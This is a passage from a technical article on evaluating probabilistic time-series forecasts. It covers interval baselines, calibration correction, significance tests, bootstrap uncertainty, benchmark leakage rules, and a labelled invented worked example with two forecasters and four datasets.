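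2. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 799 errors and a 95% interval, this is the 760th.
3. Add this error to the latest value to get the upper end of the interval, and subtract it to get the lower end.

If the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the past errors, it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the chosen error. Time series generally break this assumption because large errors tend to follow one another, so the coverage is not guaranteed. "Split" refers to measuring errors on data held out from training. Here no model is trained, so all past data can be used to measure errors.

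Manokhin compared this interval with 19 other methods on 2,217 series from nine public sources, forecasting one step ahead and updating the errors after each step. It had a better interval score on most series than six methods, including Manokhin's own earlier method, CSP, which it beat on 71% of series. It was about level with three methods and lost to the other ten on most series. The strongest method, SPCI, did better on 76% of series, and the simple interval's score was typically 29% higher (worse) than SPCI's. On average, the simple interval covered 91% of outcomes, which is short of 95% but above SPCI's 89%.

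All the methods ran at their default settings, so tuning might improve some of them. Even without tuning, more than half beat the simple interval, which is the latest value plus or minus a past error. The study shows that a much more complicated method can still do worse than this interval, but not that complicated methods are pointless.

At longer horizons the simple interval does badly. Manokhin also tested forecasts of 24 hours or 30 days on six seasonal datasets. The table shows five of the eight methods.

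| Method | Average rank on CRPS | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CSP-Adaptive | 3.49 | 89% |
| DeepNPTS, a trained neural network | 4.46 | 66% |
| Latest value or last season, chosen for each step | 4.61 | 84% |
| Value one season earlier | 4.74 | 85% |
| Latest value | 5.74 | 76% |

The interval around the latest value ranked last of the eight. Its width is the same at every step, although uncertainty usually grows with the horizon. If a series changes by an independent, normally distributed amount each hour, an interval that covers 95% of outcomes one hour ahead covers only 31% at 24 hours. On hourly data with a daily cycle, the value from one day earlier became a better starting point than the latest value after two or three steps, so the right simple baseline depends on the horizon.

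DeepNPTS's intervals covered only 66% of outcomes, far fewer than the seasonal baseline's. Manokhin notes that this result is for one configuration of the network. The baseline sets its interval width from past errors on the same series, but DeepNPTS's intervals received no such correction.

### Corrected and uncorrected forecasts

An evaluator can correct a finished model by relabelling its quantiles. Suppose that in past windows, 16% of outcomes fell below the utility's 0.1 quantile and 10% fell below its 0.06 quantile. The utility would then use the 0.06 quantile as the 0.1 quantile in future forecasts. Isotonic relabelling does this for all levels at once, matching each label to the coverage measured in the past windows while never giving a higher quantile a lower label.

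*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* fitted such a map for each of 14 models on the earliest 20% of windows and tested it on the later ones. It used 42 configurations with at least 50 windows. The pooled calibration error fell by 37%, but the per-step error, in which gaps at different steps can't cancel, fell by only 19%. In one of the clearer successes, coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic speeds in Seattle rose from 77% to 91%.

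A single map for all steps can't remove differences between steps. Suppose again that the 0.9 quantile covers 96% of outcomes at step 1 and 84% at step 2. Switching to a lower quantile might reduce coverage to 93% and 80%, which helps at step 1 and hurts at step 2. A higher quantile has the opposite effect. The study proves that, after any such relabelling, the per-step error is at least half the original difference between the per-step and pooled errors. Here that difference is 6 points, so a per-step error of at least 3 points must remain.

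Relabelling can even increase per-step error. Moirai-Small's coverage of hourly traffic speeds varies with the time of day, and relabelling raised its per-step error on later windows from 0.105 to 0.117. A separate map for each step could account for this variation, but each map would be fitted to only one outcome per window, which amounts to four outcomes when using a fifth of the data from a 20-window task.

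The pooled error fell by 37% when the fitting windows came only from the past, and by 67% when they were drawn at random from the whole period. A real user can't fit a map to future windows, so 37% is the realistic figure.

A map fitted only on deciles is also unreliable for quantiles outside their range. In a test with four models, isotonic relabelling gave the 0.01 quantile the same label as the 0.1 quantile, and the average coverage error at the 0.01 level rose from 7.7 to 10.3 points. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that continues beyond the deciles, reduced the error to 3.9 points.

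Some models gain much more from correction than others. Relabelling cut the pooled error by 51% for TimesFM-2.5, 40% for Chronos-2 and 16% for TiRex. Their uncorrected errors over all 55 configurations are 0.074, 0.064 and 0.050. If these fell by the same percentages, they would become 0.036, 0.038 and 0.042, and the ranking of the three models would reverse.

Evaluators should compare raw forecasts with raw forecasts, and corrected forecasts with forecasts corrected by the same method on the same past windows. The raw comparison is for people who will use a model as it comes, and the corrected one is for people with enough past outcomes to fit a correction. A paper that compares its own corrected model with uncorrected rivals credits the model with gains that come from the correction. Cho and Matteson avoid this by listing each model's original intervals next to five corrected versions.

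### Chance within a task

Even under identical conditions, a different test period might have produced a different winner. The usual check is the Diebold-Mariano test, proposed in 1995. The evaluator subtracts one model's loss from the other's at each forecast origin, then divides the mean difference by its standard error. A test statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

The standard error must allow for overlapping windows. Suppose the utility issues a seven-day forecast every day for 100 days. Model A's average loss is 2 megawatts lower than model B's, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. If the differences were independent, the standard error would be 10/√100 = 1 megawatt and the test statistic would be −2.0, which is just significant.

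But consecutive forecasts share six of their seven days. If the correlation between two differences equals the share of days they have in common, it is 6/7 for neighbouring origins, 5/7 for origins two days apart, and so on down to zero. The variance of the mean is then larger by a factor of

1 + 2 × (6/7 + 5/7 + 4/7 + 3/7 + 2/7 + 1/7) = 7.

The standard error rises to √7, or about 2.6, and the statistic shrinks to −0.76. The 100 forecasts contain about as much information as 14 separate weeks, and the apparent win could easily be due to chance.

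A significance test also doesn't show how large the advantage might be. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) proposes confidence bands for skill scores instead. The method randomly draws blocks of consecutive forecast origins, with replacement, until it has a new test set of the original length. The blocks preserve the correlation between neighbouring origins, and the scores of all models and horizons at each origin stay together. The method then recomputes every skill score, and repeating the process many times shows how much each one varies.

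The bands also account for several comparisons being made at once. If an evaluator draws separate 90% intervals for eight horizons and their errors are independent, the chance that all eight contain their true skill scores is only 43%. For time series, Pohle and colleagues recommend a version called a Bonferroni band, which widens each interval so that all of them contain their true scores at least 90% of the time in large samples. For eight horizons, each interval extends 2.50 standard errors on each side instead of 1.64. For 97 tasks, it would extend 3.28, making the bands twice as wide as separate intervals.

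Pohle and colleagues used their bands to compare two models of US growth, inflation and interest rates over 116 quarters. The model whose parameters change over time had a skill score of about 15% one quarter ahead, with a band from 5.6% to 23.8%. Averaged over eight quarters, its skill score was 6.2%, with an interval from −2.3% to 14.7%, so the improvement is clear at short horizons but not overall.

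These methods need long tests. Variance estimates tend to be too low when scores are strongly correlated over time, which makes the bands too narrow. Pohle and colleagues suggest a block length of about three times the fourth root of the number of origins, which gives nine for their 116 quarters. The same rule gives six for a benchmark task with 20 windows, so each new test would consist of only four blocks.

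### Chance across tasks

A model can be reliably better than another on every task in a benchmark and still do worse on a different selection of tasks. Shchur and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from task selection with a paired bootstrap. They draw 100 tasks with replacement from fev-bench's 100, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and then recompute one model's win rate and skill score against another. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

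"Paired" means that each time a task is drawn, the sample includes both models' scores on it. Some samples contain more easy tasks than others, but this affects both models alike and largely cancels out. By this method, Chronos-2 was significantly better than every other model in the original fev-bench results, while the difference between TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 was not significant.

The method treats tasks as independent, and on GIFT-Eval they are not. Of its 55 combinations of dataset and frequency, 34 appear at one horizon and 21 at three, which makes 97 tasks. If two equally good models competed on 97 independent tasks, the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.25/97), or 5.1 percentage points. Now suppose that a model which wins on a dataset at one horizon also wins at the other two. Each of those 21 results then counts three times, and the standard error is

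√(0.25 × (34 × 1² + 21 × 3²))/97 = 7.7 points.

Real results lie between these extremes. The remedy is to draw whole datasets and include all of a dataset's tasks each time it is drawn. GIFT-Eval uses some datasets at several frequencies, so the draws should come from its 23 datasets, not its 55 dataset-frequency combinations.

Meyer and colleagues report that t0-alpha beats Toto 2.0 on 33% of the tasks, with a confidence interval from 24% to 42%, about the width that 97 independent tasks would give. In the extreme case above, the interval would run from 19% to 47%. It would still exclude 50%, so the conclusion is fairly safe, but if the win rate were closer to 50%, the wider interval might include 50%.

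The same correction matters even more for Manokhin's result. The simple interval beat CSP on 71% of series, and resampling the series gives a confidence interval from 69% to 73%. But 862 of the 2,217 series come from one collection of traffic data, where the win rate was 58%. Treating the nine sources as the units gives a standard error of about 6 points and an interval from roughly 59% to 84%. The simple interval probably is better than CSP at one step, but the estimate of its advantage is much less precise than it would be with 2,217 independent series.

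Comparing many models at once adds to the uncertainty. In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) ranked 38 methods on 31 groups of spare parts with different demand patterns. Under the Nemenyi test, which corrects for comparing every pair of methods, two average ranks had to differ by 10.9 places to be significantly different. The top 20 methods were all within 9.1 places of one another, so the test found no significant differences among them. Shchur and colleagues object that this test is often too cautious and doesn't show how large a difference is, so they prefer confidence intervals.

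### Chance across training runs

Training a model again with a different random starting point and order of training data would produce a slightly different model. Testing a single trained model on more windows or tasks would not show how much its score would change with retraining. If a skill score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across training runs, the difference between two models, each trained once, has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from this source alone, so a lead of 1 point could be luck.

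Variation between training runs doesn't matter to someone choosing between two released models, because they will use exactly those versions. But a claim that one architecture or training method is better than another needs several training runs of each. That is expensive for the largest models but often feasible for small ones. The t0-alpha model, for example, took 28 hours to train on four graphics processors.

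### Leaked data and failed runs

A model trained on the earlier part of a test series is already familiar with that series, even if it did not train on the test outcomes. Fev-bench therefore asks developers to report overlap with either part. The same data at another frequency does not count as overlap. This leaves a gap, because a model trained on hourly readings has in effect also trained on the daily totals.

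An evaluator can deal with a leaked task in four ways.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the result but keep it | loses no data | the inflated score still counts in the average |
| Drop the task for that model | removes the inflated score | models no longer take the same test |
| Drop the task for all models | keeps the test the same | the benchmark shrinks with every leaky model |
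| Replace the score with another model's | keeps the test the same and complete | part of the model's average belongs to another model |

If a model has trained on a task's test data, fev-bench replaces its score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt. At the benchmark's release, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest model that forecasts each series separately and had not trained on any of the benchmark's data. Shchur and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason not to train on the test data, without punishing them too severely for admitting it. To check the effect, they dropped the ten tasks on which at least one model had a leak, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

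Moirai 2.0 had to be left out of this check because 28% of its tasks had leaks. Its scores on those tasks were replaced with Chronos-Bolt's, so more than a quarter of its published result is Chronos-Bolt's, and the two models' skill scores differ by only 0.4 points. Replacement works well for a model with a few leaks, but with this many the average describes a mixture of two models. Reporting a leak also improves the score of any model that is worse than Chronos-Bolt.

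When a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, fev-bench gives it the seasonal naive forecast's score for that task. Leaving the task out would reward models that fail on difficult data. But a model can still score better by failing if its forecast would have been worse than the baseline's. For example, AutoETS has a skill score far below zero and would have scored better if it had crashed on its worst tasks.

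Chin and colleagues, by contrast, log and count every failure and never fill in a baseline's score, because doing so would make a method seem to work on more series than it does. On a public spare-parts dataset, five of the seven deep-learning methods produced valid forecasts for only some of the series and got no rank. One of them, DeepAR, would have ranked seventh by its average error on its subset, but it is impossible to tell whether it would have kept that rank on the full dataset.

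Withholding a rank represents a method that often fails more accurately, but substituting scores is more practical when a model fails on one task in a hundred. Publishing the number of replaced scores next to the average, as fev-bench does, lets readers judge how much the average depends on substitution. Substitution is unsuitable for coverage and width, because the coverage of Chronos-Bolt's intervals is no evidence about another model's calibration. For these measures, the evaluator should use only the tasks that every model completed without data leakage, and state how many there were.

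### Tests that prevent leakage

All these rules rely on developers to disclose what they trained on. Shchur and colleagues consider this the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting training data from a model's behaviour remains unsolved. Two other designs do not depend on developers' disclosures.

Organisers can withhold the outcomes, as in many forecasting competitions. They must then limit the number of submissions, since someone who could submit thousands of forecasts would learn the hidden outcomes from the scores. They also can't publish errors for each series, so developers don't find out where their models fail.

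Live benchmarks such as Impermanent instead store each model's quantile forecasts before a deadline and score them once the outcomes arrive. This is slow, since twenty separate windows of week-ahead forecasts take 20 weeks to collect and a single 12-month forecast takes a year. All the series also share whatever was unusual about those months. Shchur and colleagues therefore see live tests as an addition to fixed benchmarks, not a substitute. Developers can use a fixed benchmark while they build a model and a live one to check that it still outperforms other models on new data.

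## A worked report on two forecasters and four datasets

Forecasters A and B and all their results are invented. Each forecaster predicted 50 non-overlapping windows of 24 steps on each of four datasets. The loss is the pinball loss averaged over the nine deciles. Losses and widths are relative to those of the seasonal naive forecast, whose 80% intervals cover exactly 80% of outcomes on every dataset.

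| Dataset | Loss, A | Loss, B | Coverage, A | Coverage, B | Width, A | Width, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 0.60 | 0.70 | 78% | 88% | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| River flow | 0.70 | 0.80 | 79% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Road traffic | 0.80 | 0.90 | 77% | 89% | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| Gas prices | 1.40 | 0.70 | 50% | 71% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Each coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

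### Reading the columns

A has the lower loss on three of the four datasets, by 11% to 14%. On gas prices, its loss is twice B's and 40% above the baseline's. That one result gives B the better mean relative loss (0.775 against 0.875) and the better skill score (22.9% against 17.2%). Without gas prices, A's skill score would be 30.5% and B's 20.4%. With gas prices included, B has the better skill score only if A's relative loss on that dataset is above 1.05.

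B's average coverage is exactly 80%, but its coverage on every dataset is off by 8 or 9 points, almost three standard errors. A averages 71% because its gap on one dataset is −30 points. Its gaps on electricity, river flow and traffic are −2, −1 and −3 points, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an average absolute gap of 2.4 points by chance alone. The mean absolute gap over all four datasets is 9.0 points for A and 8.5 for B, so it barely distinguishes one severe failure from moderate errors everywhere. Adding the range of absolute gaps, 1 to 30 points for A and 8 to 9 for B, shows the difference.

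B's pattern is common. *Think Before You Forecast* (Liang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a baseline whose 90% intervals around TimesFM-2.0 forecasts covered 95.9% of outcomes on ETTh1 and 84.8% on ETTh2, but coverage averaged just under 90% over six datasets. In the simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, average coverage of TimesFM-3's 80% intervals was between 80.2% and 83.4% at every history length. Coverage ranged from 58.3% to 92.1% across the 36 individual scenarios, each of which combined one type of series with one history length.

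The widths help to explain the losses. On river flow, both forecasters' intervals are equally wide, but A's cover 79% of outcomes and B's 72%, so A's are better placed. On electricity demand, B's intervals cover 88% of outcomes and A's 78%, but B's are 55% wider. If errors were normally distributed, the extra coverage would take only 27% more width, so B also has larger errors. Correcting B's widths would therefore not reduce its loss to A's level. With normal errors, it would lower B's loss by only about 1%.

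On road traffic, B's intervals are wider than the baseline's, although its loss is 10% lower. B's intervals cover 89% of outcomes and would still cover 80% if they were about 20% narrower.

### What went wrong on gas prices

On gas prices, A has the narrowest intervals in the table, the lowest coverage and the highest loss. Narrow intervals with low coverage suggest overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain a loss this high. If A's errors were normally distributed and its intervals correctly centred, intervals half as wide as the baseline's with 50% coverage would imply errors about 5% smaller than the baseline's and a relative loss of about 1.0. The same calculation comes within about 5% of the actual loss for the other seven entries in the table. A's loss of 1.40 means that some gas prices were much further outside its intervals than normally distributed errors would put them.

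One possible cause is a sharp rise in prices. Suppose A kept forecasting near the old level for 35% of the steps and missed all of them. If it did as well on the other 65% as on road traffic, with 77% coverage and a relative loss of 0.80, its overall coverage would be 50%. Its relative loss on the missed steps would have to be about 2.5 to give 1.40 overall.

The evaluator can check this by computing coverage for each window. If prices jumped, coverage would be near zero in some windows and normal in the rest, and A would need a way to adapt to new price levels. If coverage were instead about 50% in most windows, the obvious thing to try would be wider intervals.

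Liang and colleagues report a real case in which the intervals were too narrow. They made many altered versions of a model's forecast and used the spread among them directly as a 90% interval. These intervals were about a seventh as wide as the baseline's and covered only 31.4% of outcomes, and their weighted interval score was 60% worse. The spread measured how much the forecast changed when the model's input changed, which was far less than the forecast's error. After they corrected the intervals using past errors, coverage was 90.7% and the score was 2.9% better than the baseline's.

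### Which forecaster suits which user

A utility that forecasts electricity demand and checks its forecasts regularly should probably choose A. On the electricity dataset, A's loss is 14% lower than B's, and its coverage is close to 80%. The utility should still track recent coverage and have another forecaster ready in case coverage drops.

B is safer for a company that forecasts thousands of unrelated series without anyone checking them. It beats the baseline on every dataset, and its loss is never more than 17% higher than A's. On gas prices, A's loss is twice B's.

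Ebrahim and colleagues make the same kind of worst-case comparison for point errors. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any scenario, while each classical method's error was at least 2.2 times the best in some scenario. But this ratio also depends on which other methods are compared. In a later version of the simulation, the classical methods had to detect seasonality themselves, and the smallest worst-case ratio among them fell from 2.12 to 1.58, although they had not become more accurate. The ratio fell because the seasonal naive forecast was no longer given the season length, which had made it the best method in the scenario that determined the ratio.

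Someone who needs reliable 80% intervals on all four datasets can't use either forecaster unchanged. B's intervals are too wide on electricity demand and road traffic and too narrow on river flow and gas prices, so the same correction won't work for every dataset.

Using A for three datasets and B for gas prices would give a skill score of 30.4%, but this figure is too optimistic because the choice of forecaster for each dataset relies on the test results. A fair test would base the choice on earlier windows and score it on later ones.

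### Why four datasets cannot settle a general ranking

Two equally good forecasters would split four datasets 3 to 1 or more unevenly 62.5% of the time. One of them would win all four 12.5% of the time, so no win count could be significant at the 5% level.

The skill scores are no more conclusive. If an evaluator repeatedly draws four datasets with replacement from these four, 32% of the samples will not include gas prices. A has the better skill score in all of those samples, and B in all the others. A's typical loss is 1.07 times B's, with a rough 95% interval from 0.56 to 2.08. If results generally varied this much between datasets, it would take about 130 independent datasets to show that a 7% difference was not due to chance.

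More data can reveal differences between methods that perform similarly. Sabashvili at first found no significant difference between the best three of eight interval methods, and could rank them only after adding more sales series. Fixing the number of series in advance is better, because adding data until a difference becomes significant makes false positives more likely.

The test setup can also change which model comes out best. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (Monahan and da Silva, 2026) compared three models of daily particulate pollution at 425 European monitoring stations. Switching from a single split between training and test data to a rolling-origin test changed the best model at 35.3% of stations. Smaller changes within one type of test, such as shifting the refitting dates by two weeks, changed it at no more than 4.9%. With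 nine models, switching between the two types of test changed the best model at 60.2% of stations.

Both tests can be valid, because a user who fits a model once may need a different model from a user who refits it regularly. But a ranking from one test may not apply to the other, so a paper has to state which test it used.

### The table to print

A paper should print the results for every dataset, including the baseline's, and then the summaries. The table below shows this layout with the rows for gas prices filled in. Each of the other datasets would have the same three rows. The additional numbers are also invented.

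| Dataset | Forecaster | Scaled loss | Relative loss | Outcomes below / inside / above the interval | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas prices, 50 windows of 24 steps | Seasonal naive | 0.50 ± 0.04 | 1.00 | 10% / 80% / 10% | 1.00 |
| | A | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 1.40 | 8% / 50% / 42% | 0.50 |
| | B | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.70 | 13% / 71% / 16% | 0.60 |
| All four datasets | A | | 0.83 (0.46 to 1.49) | mean absolute gap 9.0 points (1 to 30) | 0.61 (0.45 to 0.81) |
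| | B | | 0.77 (0.64 to 0.93) | mean absolute gap 8.5 points (8 to 9) | 0.77 (0.51 to 1.15) |

The scaled loss lets readers recompute the comparison with another baseline, and its standard error reflects the variation between windows. Readers need the baseline's coverage to interpret the relative widths, because a relative width of 0.65 would be much less impressive if the baseline covered 95% of outcomes. The split of the outcomes shows that nearly all of A's misses on gas prices were above its intervals, which fits the explanation that prices jumped.

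The summary rows give geometric means for loss and width, with 95% intervals that reflect variation between datasets. For the coverage gap, the brackets give the smallest and largest values. B's interval for relative loss lies below 1, so B probably beats the baseline on data like these. A's interval runs from 0.46 to 1.49, so A may or may not beat it. Both intervals assume that the logarithms of the relative losses are normally distributed, which is doubtful for A because of its result on gas prices.

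For a benchmark with 97 tasks, the rows for each task can go in an appendix or a downloadable file. The main text should then list the tasks with the largest losses and coverage gaps.

### Details that others need

To repeat the test, other researchers need to know:

- the source and version of each dataset, and what the evaluators did with missing values and excluded series
- the forecast origins, the horizon, and whether the models were refitted during the test
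- the exact version of each model and software package, the length of history it received and any extra inputs
- the quantile levels that each model predicts, and how the evaluators sorted, interpolated, extrapolated or corrected them
- the formula for each score, including any factor of 2, the divisor and the season length
- how the baseline's intervals were made
- the order of averaging over steps, series and datasets, and every score that was replaced or left out
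- what the evaluators resampled to measure uncertainty, and the random seeds
- which analyses they planned before seeing the results.

Meyer and colleagues disclose that t0-alpha's training data overlapped with eight tasks in fev-bench. The benchmark replaces the model's scores on such tasks, which gives t0-alpha a skill score of 42.2%. The skill score would have been 42.9% with the model's own forecasts on those tasks.

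Checklists in other fields add some useful points. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) calls on providers to archive or register their live forecasts and to disclose how the live system differs from the one that produced any retrospective forecasts. Under the EPIFORGE guidelines for epidemic forecasts, authors should justify the forecast horizon and state whether they forecast in real time or retrospectively. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) reproduces the guidelines with page references, so readers can check each item quickly.

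Publishing the raw quantile forecasts makes up for many omissions, because others can then compute any missing score. Ebrahim and colleagues deposited theirs for this purpose, along with the code and a log of fifteen departures from their original plan. They admit that only their own computer's timestamps show that they last edited the plan 22 minutes before producing the first forecast, because they didn't publish the plan until the next day.

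### What three papers from 2026 report

| | Liang and colleagues | Ebrahim and colleagues | Meyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the quantiles | weighted interval score, relative to a baseline | scaled pinball loss and interval score | CRPS and scaled quantile loss, relative to seasonal naive |
| Coverage | 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, with 90% also by dataset | 60% and 80% intervals, with the range over scenarios | eleven quantile levels and two intervals, for t0-alpha |
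| Width | 90% intervals, averaged over datasets | 60% and 80% intervals | not given alongside coverage |
| Uncertainty | none in the main table of interval results | simulation errors and bootstrap intervals | intervals for win rates, none for the main scores |

Ebrahim and colleagues come closest to the layout above. In their simulation study, they report all three measures and give coverage gaps by scenario as well as on average. Their main table for the M4 competition data, however, lists coverage and the interval score but not width or pinball loss.

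Liang and colleagues report coverage by dataset, which shows the large gaps on ETTh1 and ETTh2. But their table doesn't include widths, so readers can't tell how much narrower the intervals were where coverage was too low. The 2.9% improvement in the weighted interval score is an average over 108 combinations of model, dataset and seed. These come from only six datasets, four of them from the ETT collection, so the improvement is less certain than it would be if the 108 results were independent.

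Meyer and colleagues report coverage in more detail than the other two papers, but they don't report widths, so readers can't tell how much of a difference in coverage comes from narrower intervals. Their newer model, t0-beta, ranks third on GIFT-Eval with a CRPS 0.45% below that of the next model. An interval for that difference would show whether the two models can be reliably ranked.

Other papers leave out the score instead. Cho and Matteson list coverage and median width for each dataset, but their main table has no pinball loss or interval score. On New York electricity demand, one to four days ahead, their correction raised the coverage of TimesFM's 80% intervals from 72.1% to 79.1% and made them 19% wider. If the errors were normal, that gain in coverage would require about 16% more width, so 19% looks reasonable, but the interval score would have measured the trade-off directly.
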